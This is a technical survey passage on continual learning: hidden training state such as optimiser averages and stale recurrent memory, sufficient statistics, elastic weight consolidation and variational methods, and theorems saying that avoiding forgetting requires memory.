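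Only the appendix's remark that consistent updates may require access to past data holds up. This is true of any learner whose state has lost something relevant. The useful question is then whether the state is sufficient, meaning that it keeps everything in the past data that matters later. A learner can meet the update condition with a very poor state. The condition is still useful as a check, because a description of a learner that fails it has left out something that affects training.

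### What common training procedures leave out

Practitioners often describe a training run by its weights and its current batch. Most real procedures need more than that.

| Procedure | What else the next step or prediction depends on | What to add to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum and Adam | Earlier gradients | The optimiser's running averages |
| Learning-rate schedule | How long training has run | A step counter |
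| Shuffled passes over stored data | Which examples this pass has already used | The rest of the current order |
| Target network | An older version of the weights | That copy and the time since its last refresh |
| Averaged weights, batch normalisation | Earlier weights or earlier activations | The running averages used for prediction |
| Recurrent network with replay | The network's memory at the start of a stored sequence | Earlier observations from which to rebuild that memory |

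Gradient descent with momentum moves the weights along a running average of gradients, v_t = βv_{t−1} + (1 − β)g_t, where g_t is the newest gradient. Two networks with the same weights and the same batch will take different steps if their averages differ, so the state must include v as well as the weights to determine the step for a given batch.

How much history v carries depends on β. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis calculate the half-life of a gradient's influence as log(0.5)/log β, which is about 6.6 steps at β = 0.9, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. *Nested Learning* (2025) makes the same point to show how little momentum can help with continual learning. At the common setting of 0.9, the latest 43 gradients make up about 99% of the average. After 1,000 steps on a new task, the last gradient from the old one has a relative weight of about 10⁻⁴⁶, so a description that omits momentum is incomplete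 but leaves out practically nothing about the old task.

Adam, the most widely used optimiser for large networks, also keeps a running average of squared gradients and divides each weight's step by its square root. That average can go stale when the task changes. If a weight had gradients of about 10 on the old task and 0.1 on the new one, the average starts the new task at about 100. With β = 0.999, it is still about 50 after 693 steps, and the weight moves about one seventieth as fast as it would with an up-to-date average. *Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation* (2026) calls adaptive optimiser state a known source of history dependence when the data change, and cites work by Lyle and colleagues that links this kind of staleness to a network's declining ability to learn new tasks.

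*STABLE* (2026), which proposes a replacement for Adam in continual learning, reports that clearing Adam's averages at task boundaries did not prevent collapse. Accuracy was 0.77% and forgetting 89.87%. If the optimiser's stored history caused catastrophic forgetting, clearing it should have helped a great deal.

*A Step Towards Forgetting* compared updates that kept the optimiser's history with updates that discarded it, starting from the same weights and taking steps of matched size. In one test with momentum on a small language model, keeping the history worsened performance on the old task, while discarding it improved performance on both the old and new tasks. In a test with Adam, keeping the history improved both tasks more than discarding it did. The effect depends on whether the accumulated direction suits the old task at that point in training, so neither keeping nor discarding the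 history reliably prevents forgetting.

Even perfect replay does not remove the effects of switching tasks. Just after a switch, networks can briefly lose old abilities before recovering them, a dip called the stability gap. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) studied this gap under joint training, where the data from all earlier tasks are available. Adam and gradient descent with momentum were less stable than the paper's own optimiser, even when their momentum was cleared at each switch.

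In a survey, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis propose, but do not run, a way to measure how much each hidden component matters. The experimenter makes two copies of the full training state at a chosen step, changes one component in one copy, and trains both on the same batches in the same order for a short window. With momentum, the window should last one or two momentum half-lives. Any difference in the predictions afterwards comes from the changed component.

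Most training runs lower the learning rate over time, so the same weights and batch lead to a large step early on and a small one later. Adding a step counter solves this, because the counter determines the learning rate. If the schedule restarts at each new task, the counter must restart too, so the learner has to know where tasks begin.

In the coin example, the constant-step running average satisfies the update condition with the single number p. Adding a count n to its state improves the learner because n records how much evidence lies behind p. It can then use the Bayesian learner's shrinking step, 1/(n + 1), and match that learner's prediction for the next flip. It must also use n when it predicts several flips together.

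The theory is less direct for neural networks. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (2026) derives upper bounds on expected forgetting for three learning-rate schedules: a constant rate, a rate that decays within each task, and a rate that decays throughout training. Comparing the two decaying schedules shows how restarting the learning rate at each task boundary affects the way small changes in earlier data carry forward into later weights. The bounds also depend on the number of tasks, the number of updates per task, and how well the tasks' gradients align.

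Training on a fixed data set usually means shuffling it, using every example once, and shuffling again. If the data set has three examples and the current pass has used two, the third is certain to come next, but it cannot be identified from the weights.

Whether the update condition holds depends again on where one draws the boundary of the learner. If the next example counts as input from outside, the weight update depends only on the current weights and that input, and the condition holds. If the data set and the drawing of examples are part of the learner, the order of the examples is part of its state. *Efficiency Ordering of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) shows that the sequence of drawn examples is not Markov on its own but becomes so when the state also includes the examples drawn so far.

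Another solution is to look at the weights only at the end of each pass. Every pass begins with a fresh shuffle, so the weights at the end of one pass depend on the past only through the weights at the end of the previous pass. Emmanouilidis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Vidal (2026) analyse training this way in *Shuffling the Data, Stretching the Step-size*. They add a small amount of random noise so that they can apply the theory of Markov chains with continuous states, and prove that the end-of-pass weights settle into a single long-run distribution.

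Shuffling makes the steps depend on each other, so the gradients are no longer correct on average at each step, as *Random Shuffling Beats SGD Only After Many Epochs on Ill-Conditioned Problems* (2021) explains. Despite this dependence, shuffling often works better than sampling with replacement. For the class of problems that Emmanouilidis and colleagues study, sampling with replacement at a constant learning rate γ stops improving at a mean squared error proportional to γ, whereas shuffled passes reach one proportional to γ².

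Deep Q-networks learn to estimate the total future reward of each action. The training target for one estimate includes another estimate, for the situation that comes next. To keep the target from moving with every update, the agent computes it with a target network, an older copy of its weights that it refreshes only occasionally. Each update therefore depends on both sets of weights, so the complete state includes both and, if refreshes follow a fixed timetable, the number of steps since the last one. Sanati and colleagues' experiments on forgetting in such agents already use the complete state, because each simulated copy has its own network, target network, optimiser and replay buffer.

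The second requirement in the appendix, that the predicted future not depend on earlier states, fails in a similar way. Some methods train one set of weights but predict with a running average of them. Batch normalisation, a common network component, uses running averages of past activations during prediction. If the state contains only the latest trained weights, the predictions also depend on earlier states. Including the averages in the state solves the problem.

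These repairs complete the description of training but add no old examples. Except in the coin model, where the count is itself evidence about the past, completing the description does not reduce forgetting.

### Memory recorded under old weights

Replay causes a more serious problem in recurrent networks because it brings in outdated hidden states. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a hidden state, a set of numbers that summarises what it has seen so far. Agents use this when the current picture does not contain everything they need, for example when an object has moved off the screen. The hidden state depends on both the observations and the weights that processed them, so a stored state becomes outdated as the weights change.

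Replay usually starts in the middle of an episode, so the learner needs an initial hidden state. If it stored the one from the original experience, that state was computed with older weights. Consider a network with one memory cell, h_t = w·h_{t−1} + o_t, which starts at h_0 = 0 and receives the observation o = 1 four times. With w = 0.5, the hidden state ends at 1.875. If training has since changed w to 0.9, the current network would have reached 3.439 from the same observations. Starting a replayed sequence from 1.875 therefore trains the current network from a hidden state it would not have produced.

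If the learner state includes the buffer that holds this stale value, the update condition always holds, but the learner can still train on the wrong memory.

In *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues studied this problem in agents that collect experience in parallel and learn from a shared buffer. They examined how the network's internal representations drift and its recorded recurrent states go stale during the delay between recording an experience and training on it. Their agent, R2D2, used the same network design and settings for every game and quadrupled the previous best result on Atari-57, a standard collection of 57 video games.

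*Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (Clark, Evers and Hare, 2025) describes the two remedies that R2D2 introduced. The agent can store the hidden state along with the experience and accept some staleness. It can also use a burn-in, in which the current network runs through some earlier observations to rebuild its memory before it begins to train. R2D2 used batches of 64 sequences, each with 40 burn-in steps followed by 80 training steps.

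In the one-cell example, each burn-in step multiplies the error in the starting state by w. At w = 0.9, 40 steps reduce the error to about 1.5% of its original size, which leaves an error of about 0.02 if burn-in starts from the stale value of 1.875 and about 0.05 if it starts from zero. At w = 0.99, 67% of the error remains after 40 steps. Burn-in therefore works well only when the network's memory is short, but long memory is the main reason to use a recurrent network.

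Later studies differ on how much stale states matter. *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (2019), which built on R2D2, found that storing stale states was no better than starting from zero with a burn-in. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried using gradients to refresh the stored hidden states during training and found little difference from leaving them stale. The agent in that study also gave its target network the hidden state stored for the main network, which created a second mismatch because the two networks have different weights.

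In image-based games, a large part of the network, the encoder, turns each picture into a short list of numbers, which the recurrent part takes as input. Clark and colleagues avoided part of the problem by taking these encodings from a separate image classifier that never changes during training. The agent can therefore store the encodings once and reuse them indefinitely. It then rebuilds its memory by running the current recurrent weights over up to 160 stored steps. Adding this method to an existing agent without recurrence improved its typical score on the Atari games by 35.6%.

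The method also performed 22.9% better than a conventional recurrent version on a subset of five games and took 84% less time. The comparison is not entirely even, because the conventional version could use only 20 past steps, as a longer context would have taken more than 300 hours. For each batch, R2D2 needs 15,360 passes through the encoder to update 5,120 value estimates, while Clark and colleagues' method needs 512 passes to update 256, so the number of passes per estimate is similar. But most of R2D2's estimates come from neighbouring moments in the same 64 sequences, so each adds less new information than an independent sample would.

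Clark and colleagues also tested stale encodings directly. They stored the outputs of the agent's own encoder in the buffer and left them there as the encoder changed. Performance fell only slightly. A slower-moving copy of the encoder, meant to reduce the staleness, made performance worse.

These results make it unlikely that a moderate mismatch ruins training, at least in Atari games. They don't show how the mismatch grows over a long sequence of tasks, where a buffer may hold experience from many thousands of updates ago. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026), recurrent networks that learned a series of cognitive tasks with replay kept their accuracy stable while their hidden states went on changing. States from the same part of a task stayed much more similar than they did without replay, but the similarity declined gradually as the time between measurements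 grew. A hidden state recorded early on would therefore become more outdated even where replay preserved performance.

Every stored quantity that depends on the weights, such as a hidden state, an encoding or an action chosen under an old policy, becomes outdated as the weights change. Raw observations do not, because they do not depend on the weights. A learner that stores only raw data can always recompute the other quantities, but it must process the sequence from the beginning.

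### When a run cannot repeat itself

Experiments with language models show how much this ageing can matter. In reinforcement learning, a language model generates answers, called rollouts, a checker marks each one right or wrong, and an update raises the probability of the correct ones. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) saved every batch of rollouts from such a run, then restarted from the same initial model and applied the same updates to the same batches in the same order.

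The second run did not reproduce the first, as it would have if the updates were fully deterministic, since both runs had the same starting state and inputs. On a test of 500 mathematics problems, the replayed model's score rose at first, then fell to nearly zero by step 100. With a standard correction, which reweights the old rollouts by how likely the current model would be to produce them, the score did not drop sharply until about step 600.

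Sheng and colleagues trace the collapse to the update rule, which compares each answer's reward with the average success rate on that problem. On fresh rollouts, subtracting this average has no effect on the expected update. On rollouts from a slightly different model, the subtraction pushes the replayed model away from the one that produced them. Tiny numerical differences between the two runs are enough to start this drift, and each update can then widen the gap. In a second experiment, the difference between the two models' predictions grew by several orders of magnitude as performance collapsed.

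The update condition guarantees that identical states and inputs lead to the same distribution of next states, but it does not limit how fast two nearly identical states can move apart.

Sheng and colleagues solved the problem by training the model to reproduce all the saved rollouts, right and wrong, without using the rewards. This update pulls the replayed model back towards the one that generated each batch, so errors shrink. With one update per batch in the original order, the replayed model's scores stayed on average within 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points of the original run's on four benchmarks.

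The order of the batches mattered too. When Sheng and colleagues played them in reverse, the score on the mathematics test rose from about 57% to 70% within 100 updates, because the model learned from the best rollouts first. It then fell back to about 57% as the batches came from earlier and weaker versions of the model. Shuffling the batches gave a result between those of the original and reversed orders. All three runs used every rollout once, so the differences in final scores came entirely from the order. An exact Bayesian learner that treated the data as exchangeable would have ended in the same state each time.

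The result also complicates the idea that replay works by restoring random order, because the target improved during the run and later batches were better evidence than earlier ones. Shuffling would be right if all the batches were equally good evidence about one fixed target. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026), a method for reusing rollouts while a language model is still training, also favors recent data. It discards stored rollouts once the current policy has moved too far from the one that produced them, and most of the rollouts it reuses come from recent versions of the model.

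## When a fixed-size memory is enough

A learner can discard its data and lose nothing if its state is sufficient, meaning that the state keeps everything that matters later. A state is not sufficient if two past streams can both lead to it but require different answers later. The last section gave an example, in which two networks shared the weights (1, 1).

### A mean needs two numbers, a median needs everything

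A learner that reports the average of a stream needs only the count n and the current mean m. When a value x arrives, the new mean is m + (x − m)/(n + 1). The learner needs the count because it determines how far a new value moves the mean. If the mean is 5 and a 9 arrives, the new mean is 7 after one earlier value but 6 after three. With both numbers, the learner reports the same average as if it had kept every value.

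The median, or middle value, is different because it can't be updated from the count and the current median alone. The streams {2, 4, 9} and {0, 4, 5} both contain three numbers and have median 4. If a 1 arrives, the first median becomes 3 and the second becomes 2.5. A learner that kept only the count and the median would have the same memory and input in both cases, so no update rule could give both answers.

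A learner can find the exact median of a stream by storing every value, which is a simple form of replay. No smaller summary gives the exact median of every possible stream. If two very large numbers follow {2, 4, 9}, the median becomes 9, and if two very small ones follow, it becomes 2. Later values can make any old value the median, so the learner must be able to recover all of them. A reservoir sample of fixed size would give only an approximate median.

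The memory required depends on which values the stream can contain and what the learner must report. If every value is a whole number from 0 to 9, ten counters are enough to find the median, however long the stream. A learner that stores the count and mean must also store the sum of the squares to report the variance.

### The Bayesian recursion and linear regression

Statisticians define sufficiency relative to a model with an unknown parameter θ. *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016) gives the Bayesian definition, in which a summary of the data is sufficient if it leads to the same belief about θ as the full data, whatever the learner believed at the start.

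Bayes' rule provides one such summary. If the data sets D₁, D₂ and so on are independent of each other given θ, then

p(θ | D₁, …, D_T) ∝ p(D_T | θ) · p(θ | D₁, …, D_{T−1})

The new belief, or posterior, is proportional to the old posterior times the likelihood, which is the probability of the new data under each θ. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) notes that exact updates give the same result in steps as all at once, in any order. The old posterior is therefore a sufficient state, which fits the earlier theorem that exact Bayesian updates do not forget. But a posterior is a function over all possible values of θ, and the recursion does not determine how many numbers it takes to store one.

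For linear regression with Gaussian noise, it takes a fixed number. Each answer is y = xᵀθ plus noise of known variance σ². If X has one row per example and y lists the answers, the logarithm of the likelihood is, up to a constant,

−(1/2σ²)(θᵀXᵀXθ − 2θᵀXᵀy + yᵀy)

The last term does not involve θ, so the data affect the belief only through XᵀX and Xᵀy. Both are sums over examples, so the learner can add xxᵀ to the first and yx to the second for each new example, then discard the example.

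This also solves the two-weight problem. Task A, with input (1, 1) and answer 2, gives XᵀX = [[1, 1], [1, 1]] and Xᵀy = (2, 2). Task B, with input (1, 0) and answer 0, changes XᵀX to [[2, 1], [1, 1]] and leaves Xᵀy unchanged. Without keeping either example, the learner can solve XᵀXθ = Xᵀy to get the weights (0, 2), which are correct for both tasks.

The memory needed to store XᵀX and Xᵀy grows with the square of the number of inputs. XᵀX is symmetric, so with 1,000 inputs it has 500,500 distinct entries. Xᵀy adds another 1,000, for a total of 501,500 numbers. One stored example takes 1,001 numbers, so this summary takes as much space as about 501 examples. For shorter streams, the raw data takes less space. With a million inputs, the summary would need about 500 billion numbers.

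### Which models allow a fixed-size summary

Linear regression has a fixed-size summary because of its mathematical form. In the simpler case of repeated observations x₁, …, xₙ from one distribution, the corresponding form is the exponential family:

p(x | θ) = h(x) exp(η(θ) · t(x) − A(θ))

Here t(x) is a fixed list of functions of x. When the probabilities of n independent observations are multiplied, their t values add, so the total Σt(xᵢ) and the count n are sufficient. For coin flips, t(x) is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. For a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, t(x) is the pair (x, x²).

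By the Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem, only exponential families have a sufficient summary whose size stays fixed as the data grow. The theorem assumes that observations are independent and come from the same distribution, that the set of possible values does not depend on the parameter θ, and that certain smoothness conditions hold. For other models, according to *Summary Statistics in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2015), the size of any sufficient summary increases with the sample size.

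Each condition is needed. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) gives the uniform distribution as an exception when the possible values depend on θ. If values are spread evenly between 0 and an unknown θ, the count and the largest value so far are sufficient, although this is not an exponential family. The smoothness conditions exclude tricks such as interleaving the digits of all the observations into a single number with infinitely many digits.

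The median is the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ under the Laplace model, which is outside the exponential family. The Laplace distribution's probability falls off exponentially on both sides of a sharp peak at θ, so the log-likelihood is −Σ|xᵢ − θ| up to constants. As a function of θ, it has a kink at every observation, so the learner cannot reproduce it exactly without knowing where each observation was.

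The theorem does not directly apply to neural networks in continual learning, because their data change over time and a classifier usually models only the labels, not the inputs. It also covers only exact summaries, so it leaves open whether a small approximate one would work well. A network with 32-bit weights has a fixed-size sufficient state in principle, because it has a finite number of possible weight settings and a learner could store a running likelihood for each. But that table would have 2⁶⁴ entries for a network with only two weights.

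Logistic regression, the simplest common classifier, shows why a small exact summary is unlikely. It predicts label 1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−xᵀθ)), so its log-likelihood is

Σ yᵢxᵢᵀθ − Σ log(1 + exp(xᵢᵀθ))

The first sum needs only the vector Σyᵢxᵢ, which is the same size as θ. The second does not depend on the labels, but in general each distinct input adds a differently shaped curve to it, so only the labels compress to a fixed size. In a deep network, the output is not linear in the weights, so the first sum does not compress either.

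### What a quadratic summary loses

Since the exact posterior of a neural network is too large to store, practical methods keep a simpler shape. Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the old loss with a quadratic bowl centred on the weights θ* that the network reached on the old task. While it learns the new task, it adds the penalty

(λ/2) Σ_d F_d (θ_d − θ*_d)²

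The sum runs over the weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F_d, computed from squared gradients on the old data, estimates how steeply the old loss rises when weight d moves. The method therefore stores two numbers per weight for each old task, however many examples the task had.

The approximation discards relationships between weights. In the two-weight network, task A's loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)², which rises equally steeply along either weight, so F is 1 for both. Training on B with the penalty then minimises ½w₁² + (λ/2)[(w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)²], which gives w₁ = λ/(1 + λ) and w₂ = 1. With λ = 1, the network outputs 1.5 for A instead of 2, and 0.5 for B instead of 0. Changing λ only moves error from one task to the other, since the two errors always add up to 1. If the penalty included the relationship between the weights, as (λ/2)(w₁ + w₂ − 2)² does, training would reach the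 correct weights (0, 2).

The quadratic also assumes that the curvature of the old loss doesn't change as the weights move. In logistic regression, the curvature from one example is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. If the old model gave an example a score xᵀθ of 3, then p is 0.95 and the factor is 0.045. If new training moves the score to 0, the factor rises to 0.25, more than five times as large, but the penalty still uses the old value. The penalty therefore protects the example too weakly when the model is close to getting it wrong.

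### Variational continual learning and core sets

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Variational Continual Learning*, keep an approximate probability distribution over the weights. After each task, they multiply this distribution by the new task's likelihood. They then replace the result with the closest distribution, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, in which the weights are independent and each has its own mean and variance. The method is exact if the true posterior always has this form. Otherwise, each task adds an approximation error that carries over to later tasks.

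To limit this loss, Nguyen and colleagues set aside a small sample of old examples, called a core set. They leave these examples out of the distribution that they pass from task to task. Just before making predictions, they update a copy of that distribution on the core set, then discard the copy afterwards. The stored examples therefore avoid the repeated approximations, and the learner never counts them twice.

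The tests used images of handwritten digits and of letters in different fonts. In Permuted MNIST, each of ten tasks scrambles the digits' pixels in a different fixed way. In the two split tests, the network learns to tell apart five pairs of classes, one pair at a time. The table shows average accuracy on all tasks at the end of training. Synaptic intelligence, another method that uses a quadratic penalty, measures each weight's importance during training.

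| Method | Permuted MNIST | Split MNIST | Split notMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation | 84% | 63.1% | 71% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 86% | 98.9% | 94% |
| Variational continual learning | 90% | 97.0% | 92% |
| The same with a random core set | 93% | about 98.4% | 96% |

The Permuted MNIST core set held 200 examples per task, and increasing it to 5,000 per task raised accuracy to 95.5%. Core sets of 200 performed poorly on their own, so both the distribution and the examples contributed to accuracy.

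The split tests gave the network a separate set of outputs, or head, for each task and told it which head to use. This protects much of the old knowledge without help from the posterior. Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023), in *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, found that with a single shared head, the method barely improved on ordinary gradient descent on Split MNIST. When the network had to choose among all ten digits without knowing the task, it scored 33% without a core set and 53% with a core set of 200 stored examples per task, though the second figure varied widely between runs.

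### Nearly exact inference still forgets

The variational method might fail because its independent Gaussians are too crude. Kessler and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally intensive method that samples weights in proportion to their posterior probability and becomes exact as the number of samples grows. They used a network with ten hidden units and five tasks, each of which was to separate two classes of points in a plane.

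The method needs a smooth probability function as the next task's prior, which samples alone do not provide. Kessler and colleagues therefore fitted a mixture of Gaussians, which can have several peaks, to the samples and used it as the prior. They checked that the sampling had converged and that weights drawn from the fitted mixture performed as well on the current task as the original samples did.

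The network still forgot earlier tasks. The same network reached a test accuracy of 1.0 when trained on all five tasks together with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, so it could solve them all. When it learned them in sequence, it did little better than the variational method with one head, and worse than that method with a head for each task. Kessler and colleagues attribute the forgetting to the fitted mixture, which removed probability from regions of weight space that later tasks needed.

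The experiment shows that an approximation can reproduce all of the learner's current predictions and still lose information the learner will need later. A summary that works well on the current task may therefore not be a sufficient state. The experiment does not show that exact Bayesian updating forgets, because every task after the first began from a fitted approximation.

In their second example, Kessler and colleagues use exact inference to estimate a single mean from 110 values around −1, then 110 values around +1. The estimate ends near 0, which fits neither group. With 20 values from the first task and 200 from the second, it ends near (200 − 20)/220 ≈ 0.82. They attribute this forgetting to a misspecified model, one that cannot represent the data.

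Joint training of the same model or replaying every value would give the same estimate, though, because the count and mean are sufficient statistics for this model. The error comes from using one mean for two groups. Raw data would help only if the learner later switched to a model with a separate mean for each task, since those means can be computed from the stored values but not from the count and overall mean. A summary is sufficient only for the model it was built for, so stored examples are useful if the model changes.

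### Rebuilding the old gradient

To follow the same path as joint training, a learner that uses gradient descent needs the gradient of the old loss at each set of weights it passes through, but not the old data itself. *Knowledge-Adaptation Priors* (Khan and Swaroop, 2021) shows how to rebuild this gradient from the old weights and stored inputs, without the original labels.

Their exact result covers generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression. Let φᵢ be the features of old input i, and let h turn the score φᵢᵀw into a prediction. With a penalty on large weights of strength δ, the old gradient is

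g(w) = Σ φᵢ[h(φᵢᵀw) − yᵢ] + δw

At the old solution w*, this gradient is zero. Subtracting g(w*) therefore changes nothing, and the labels cancel:

g(w) = Σ φᵢ[h(φᵢᵀw) − h(φᵢᵀw*)] + δ(w − w*)

The old model's predictions replace the labels. This works because, given the inputs, w* already contains the label information the learner needs.

A running mean shows how replaying old predictions differs from ordinary replay. Suppose the old values are 0, 0, 0 and 4, so the old estimate is w* = 1, and the learner can store one example. If it stores the 4 and counts it four times, the replay gradient is 4(w − 4), which pulls the estimate away from 1 even before new data arrive. If it instead uses the old prediction, 1, as the target, the gradient is 4(w − 1), the same as for the full data, because the weight of 4 and the target of 1 are the count and mean of the old values.

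When the buffer holds only some of the inputs, the error in the rebuilt gradient is the sum of φᵢ[h(φᵢᵀw) − h(φᵢᵀw*)] over the missing ones. This error is zero at the old weights w* and generally grows as the current weights w move away from them. Khan and Swaroop therefore store the inputs whose old predictions are most sensitive to a change in the score φᵢᵀw. In classification, these are the inputs near the boundary between classes.

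In tests on handwritten digits, the method usually matched full retraining with 2–5% of the past data, while replay with the same stored examples did worse. The results were weaker on a larger network that classified photographs, where the method fell short of full retraining even with half of the past data stored. Adjusting how strongly the model's predictions favoured one class narrowed the gap.

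A deep network's features change as its weights change, so the old labels no longer cancel exactly. This leaves a term that depends on the old network's errors and the weight penalty. If the old network fitted every example perfectly and had no weight penalty, this term would be zero, and storing all the inputs would again give the exact gradient.

Near the old weights, the error from the missing inputs is roughly the gradient of a quadratic penalty, which suggests using stored examples and a quadratic penalty together. *Improving Continual Learning by Accurate Gradient Reconstructions of the Past* (Daxberger, Swaroop and colleagues, 2023) combines two kinds of replay with such a penalty. On image benchmarks that included ImageNet, a large photo collection, this method reached more than 80% of the performance of joint training while storing less than 10% of the past data.

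### How few stored points can be enough

Stored points do not have to be real examples. Khan and Swaroop prove that, for generalised linear models, a set of artificial inputs can give the exact gradient on the old data. The set needs only as many inputs as the data have independent directions. If 100,000 examples with 1,000 features vary in only 20 directions, 20 stored vectors are enough. But each vector needs a weight, and in logistic regression the correct weights change with the model's parameters w and can be computed only from the old data.

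*Compact Memory for Continual Logistic Regression* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a practical method. In linear regression, the curvature does not depend on the model's parameters, so stored vectors with fixed weights reproduce the whole old loss, up to a constant. These vectors are another form of the XᵀX summary, and they take less space when the data vary in few directions. For logistic regression, the method chooses vectors that match the curvature at the current parameters, and the match is only approximate at other parameter values.

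A test of the method used about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, with 1,000 classes arriving 100 at a time. A pretrained network turned each photograph into features, and only the final classifier learned. With memory equal to 0.3% of the data, or fewer than four vectors per class, the method reached 60% accuracy, against 30% for replay. With 2%, the method reached 74%, close to the 77.6% of joint training. Replay therefore scored low at 0.3% partly because it used the memory poorly, as well as because the memory was small.

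*Knowledge Adaptation as Posterior Correction* (2025) extends the approach to a wider range of approximate posteriors and describes a trade-off in which the learner needs less correction from re-evaluating old examples when the posterior is more flexible. *Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning with Dynamic Gradient Guidance* (2025) applies the same view of forgetting to models that handle both images and text. It attributes forgetting to the missing gradients of old tasks and tries to approximate them.

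The ImageNet result relies on a pretrained network that never changes. If that network kept training, the same photograph would later produce different features, and the stored vectors would become outdated, like the hidden states in the last section. Kessler and colleagues face this problem in their classifier, which keeps an exact Bayesian estimate of each class's average features while the network that produces those features continues to train. Their method also stores 200 raw images per task so that the current network can process the old classes again. It scored 93.7% on Split MNIST without being given the task identity.

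## Proofs that avoiding forgetting requires memory

Linear regression has a small exact summary of past data, but neural networks don't seem to have one. A cleverer method might still avoid forgetting with little memory, so several groups have tried to rule this out by proving limits that hold whatever a method stores.

### Each task accepts a region of weights

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-HARD*, describe a continual learner as a recursion. The learner carries its weights θ and some extra information I from one task to the next:

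θ_t = A_θ(θ_{t−1}, I_{t−1}, data of task t)

I_t = A_I(θ_t, I_{t−1}, data of task t)

The stored information I can take any form. In elastic weight consolidation it is the importance of each weight, and in replay it is the buffer. Progressive networks keep all the weights they learned for earlier tasks, so their I grows with every task.

Knoblauch and colleagues then set a performance criterion for each task, such as an average loss of at most ε. The weight settings that meet it form that task's accepted region. After every task, the weights of a learner that never forgets must lie in the overlap of the accepted regions for all tasks so far.

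The weights that pass each task can be drawn as a region of a plane for the two-weight network from the introduction, with w₁ on the horizontal axis and w₂ on the vertical axis. The network passes a task if its output is within 0.1 of the right answer. The weights that pass task A, with input (1, 1) and answer 2, form a diagonal strip around the line w₁ + w₂ = 2. Those that pass task B, with input (1, 0) and answer 0, form a vertical strip from w₁ = −0.1 to w₁ = 0.1. The strips cross in a small parallelogram around (0, 2). Training on B alone moves the network from (1, 1) to (0, 1), which is inside B's strip but well outside A's. A third task with input (0, 1) and answer 3 would have a horizontal strip around w₂ = 3, which misses the parallelogram. No weights would then pass all three tasks, so no learner could avoid forgetting one of them.

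### Finding the overlap can be hard

According to the first theorem, a learner that never forgets solves an NP-hard problem. Most computer scientists doubt that any NP-hard problem can be solved quickly, because a fast method for one would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

The proof reduces the problem of deciding whether two regions overlap to the learner's problem. You could design tasks that accept exactly those regions and run the learner through them. The regions overlap if and only if the learner's final weights lie in both. The learner's problem is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether regions overlap. Knoblauch and colleagues cite results that this decision is NP-complete for polytopes and for tropical hypersurfaces. Polytopes are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions, like the parallelogram above, and tropical hypersurfaces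 are kinked surfaces made of flat pieces.

The argument for polytopes has a gap. The paper's example is linear regression in which every error must be at most ε, so each data point contributes two linear inequalities. Linear programming can check in polynomial time whether these inequalities have a common solution. A limit on the average absolute error also gives a linear programme, with one extra variable per data point. The work by Tiwary that the paper cites is about computing the whole intersection of two polytopes, for instance by listing its corners, which can be very hard even when finding a single point is easy. This gap does not affect the result for tropical hypersurfaces.

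NP-hardness is also not specific to forgetting. Joint training has to find weights in the same overlap, so the difficulty would remain even if the learner kept all its data. Approximations can remove this difficulty. Mirhosseini (2026), in *Effect of Spherical Parameter Space on Number of Non-Forgetting Tasks and Capacity*, notes that the problem takes only polynomial time if the regions are approximated by boxes, because two boxes overlap exactly when their ranges overlap for every weight.

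### What perfect memory means

The second theorem is about storage. Call two weight settings equivalent if they are acceptable for exactly the same possible tasks. The learner then needs to remember only one setting from each group of equivalent settings.

A learner has perfect memory if its state, θ_t and I_t, is enough to reconstruct a set of weight settings that all pass every task so far. The set must include at least one setting from each group of equivalent settings that still passes.

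Perfect memory therefore means knowing which solutions are still possible, and storing that knowledge may take much less space than storing the data. If the two-weight network must answer exactly, it needs to remember only the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 after task A, whether A had one example or a million copies of it. The exact Bayesian learner described earlier, which solved both tasks, also has perfect memory. Storing all the data works too, but usually takes more space.

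The paper defines equivalence slightly differently, taking the group around θ to be the overlap of all regions that contain θ. Its claim that these groups never partly overlap isn't always true. If the only possible regions are the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 2, the group around 1.5 contains 0.5, but the group around 0.5 does not contain 1.5. Grouping values of θ by which tasks accept them, as above, avoids the problem and leaves the theorem intact.

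The theorem has three conditions:

- The reconstructed set contains only settings that pass every task so far.
- The learner never adds back a setting that it has dropped.
- For every weight setting, some finite series of tasks accepts its equivalent group and nothing else.

In the proof, a learner has lost track of one viable group. By the third condition, later tasks can rule out every other group. The learner's set is then empty, which wrongly indicates that no solution exists. The two-weight network fails in a similar way if it stores only the point (1, 1) after task A, because task B then leaves (0, 2) as the only solution.

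The third condition matters most because it allows a very wide range of future tasks. If every later task were a copy of A, the point (1, 1) would be enough.

The proof also requires the learner to recognise when no weight setting solves every task so far, which is a stronger requirement than avoiding forgetting whenever possible. Suppose there are only two weight settings, a and b, and each task accepts a, b or both. Perfect memory needs three states to record whether only a, only b or both are still possible. But a learner with two states could start at a and switch only when a task rejects its current setting. It would avoid forgetting on every series of tasks that has a common solution.

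### Does replay have to beat regularisation?

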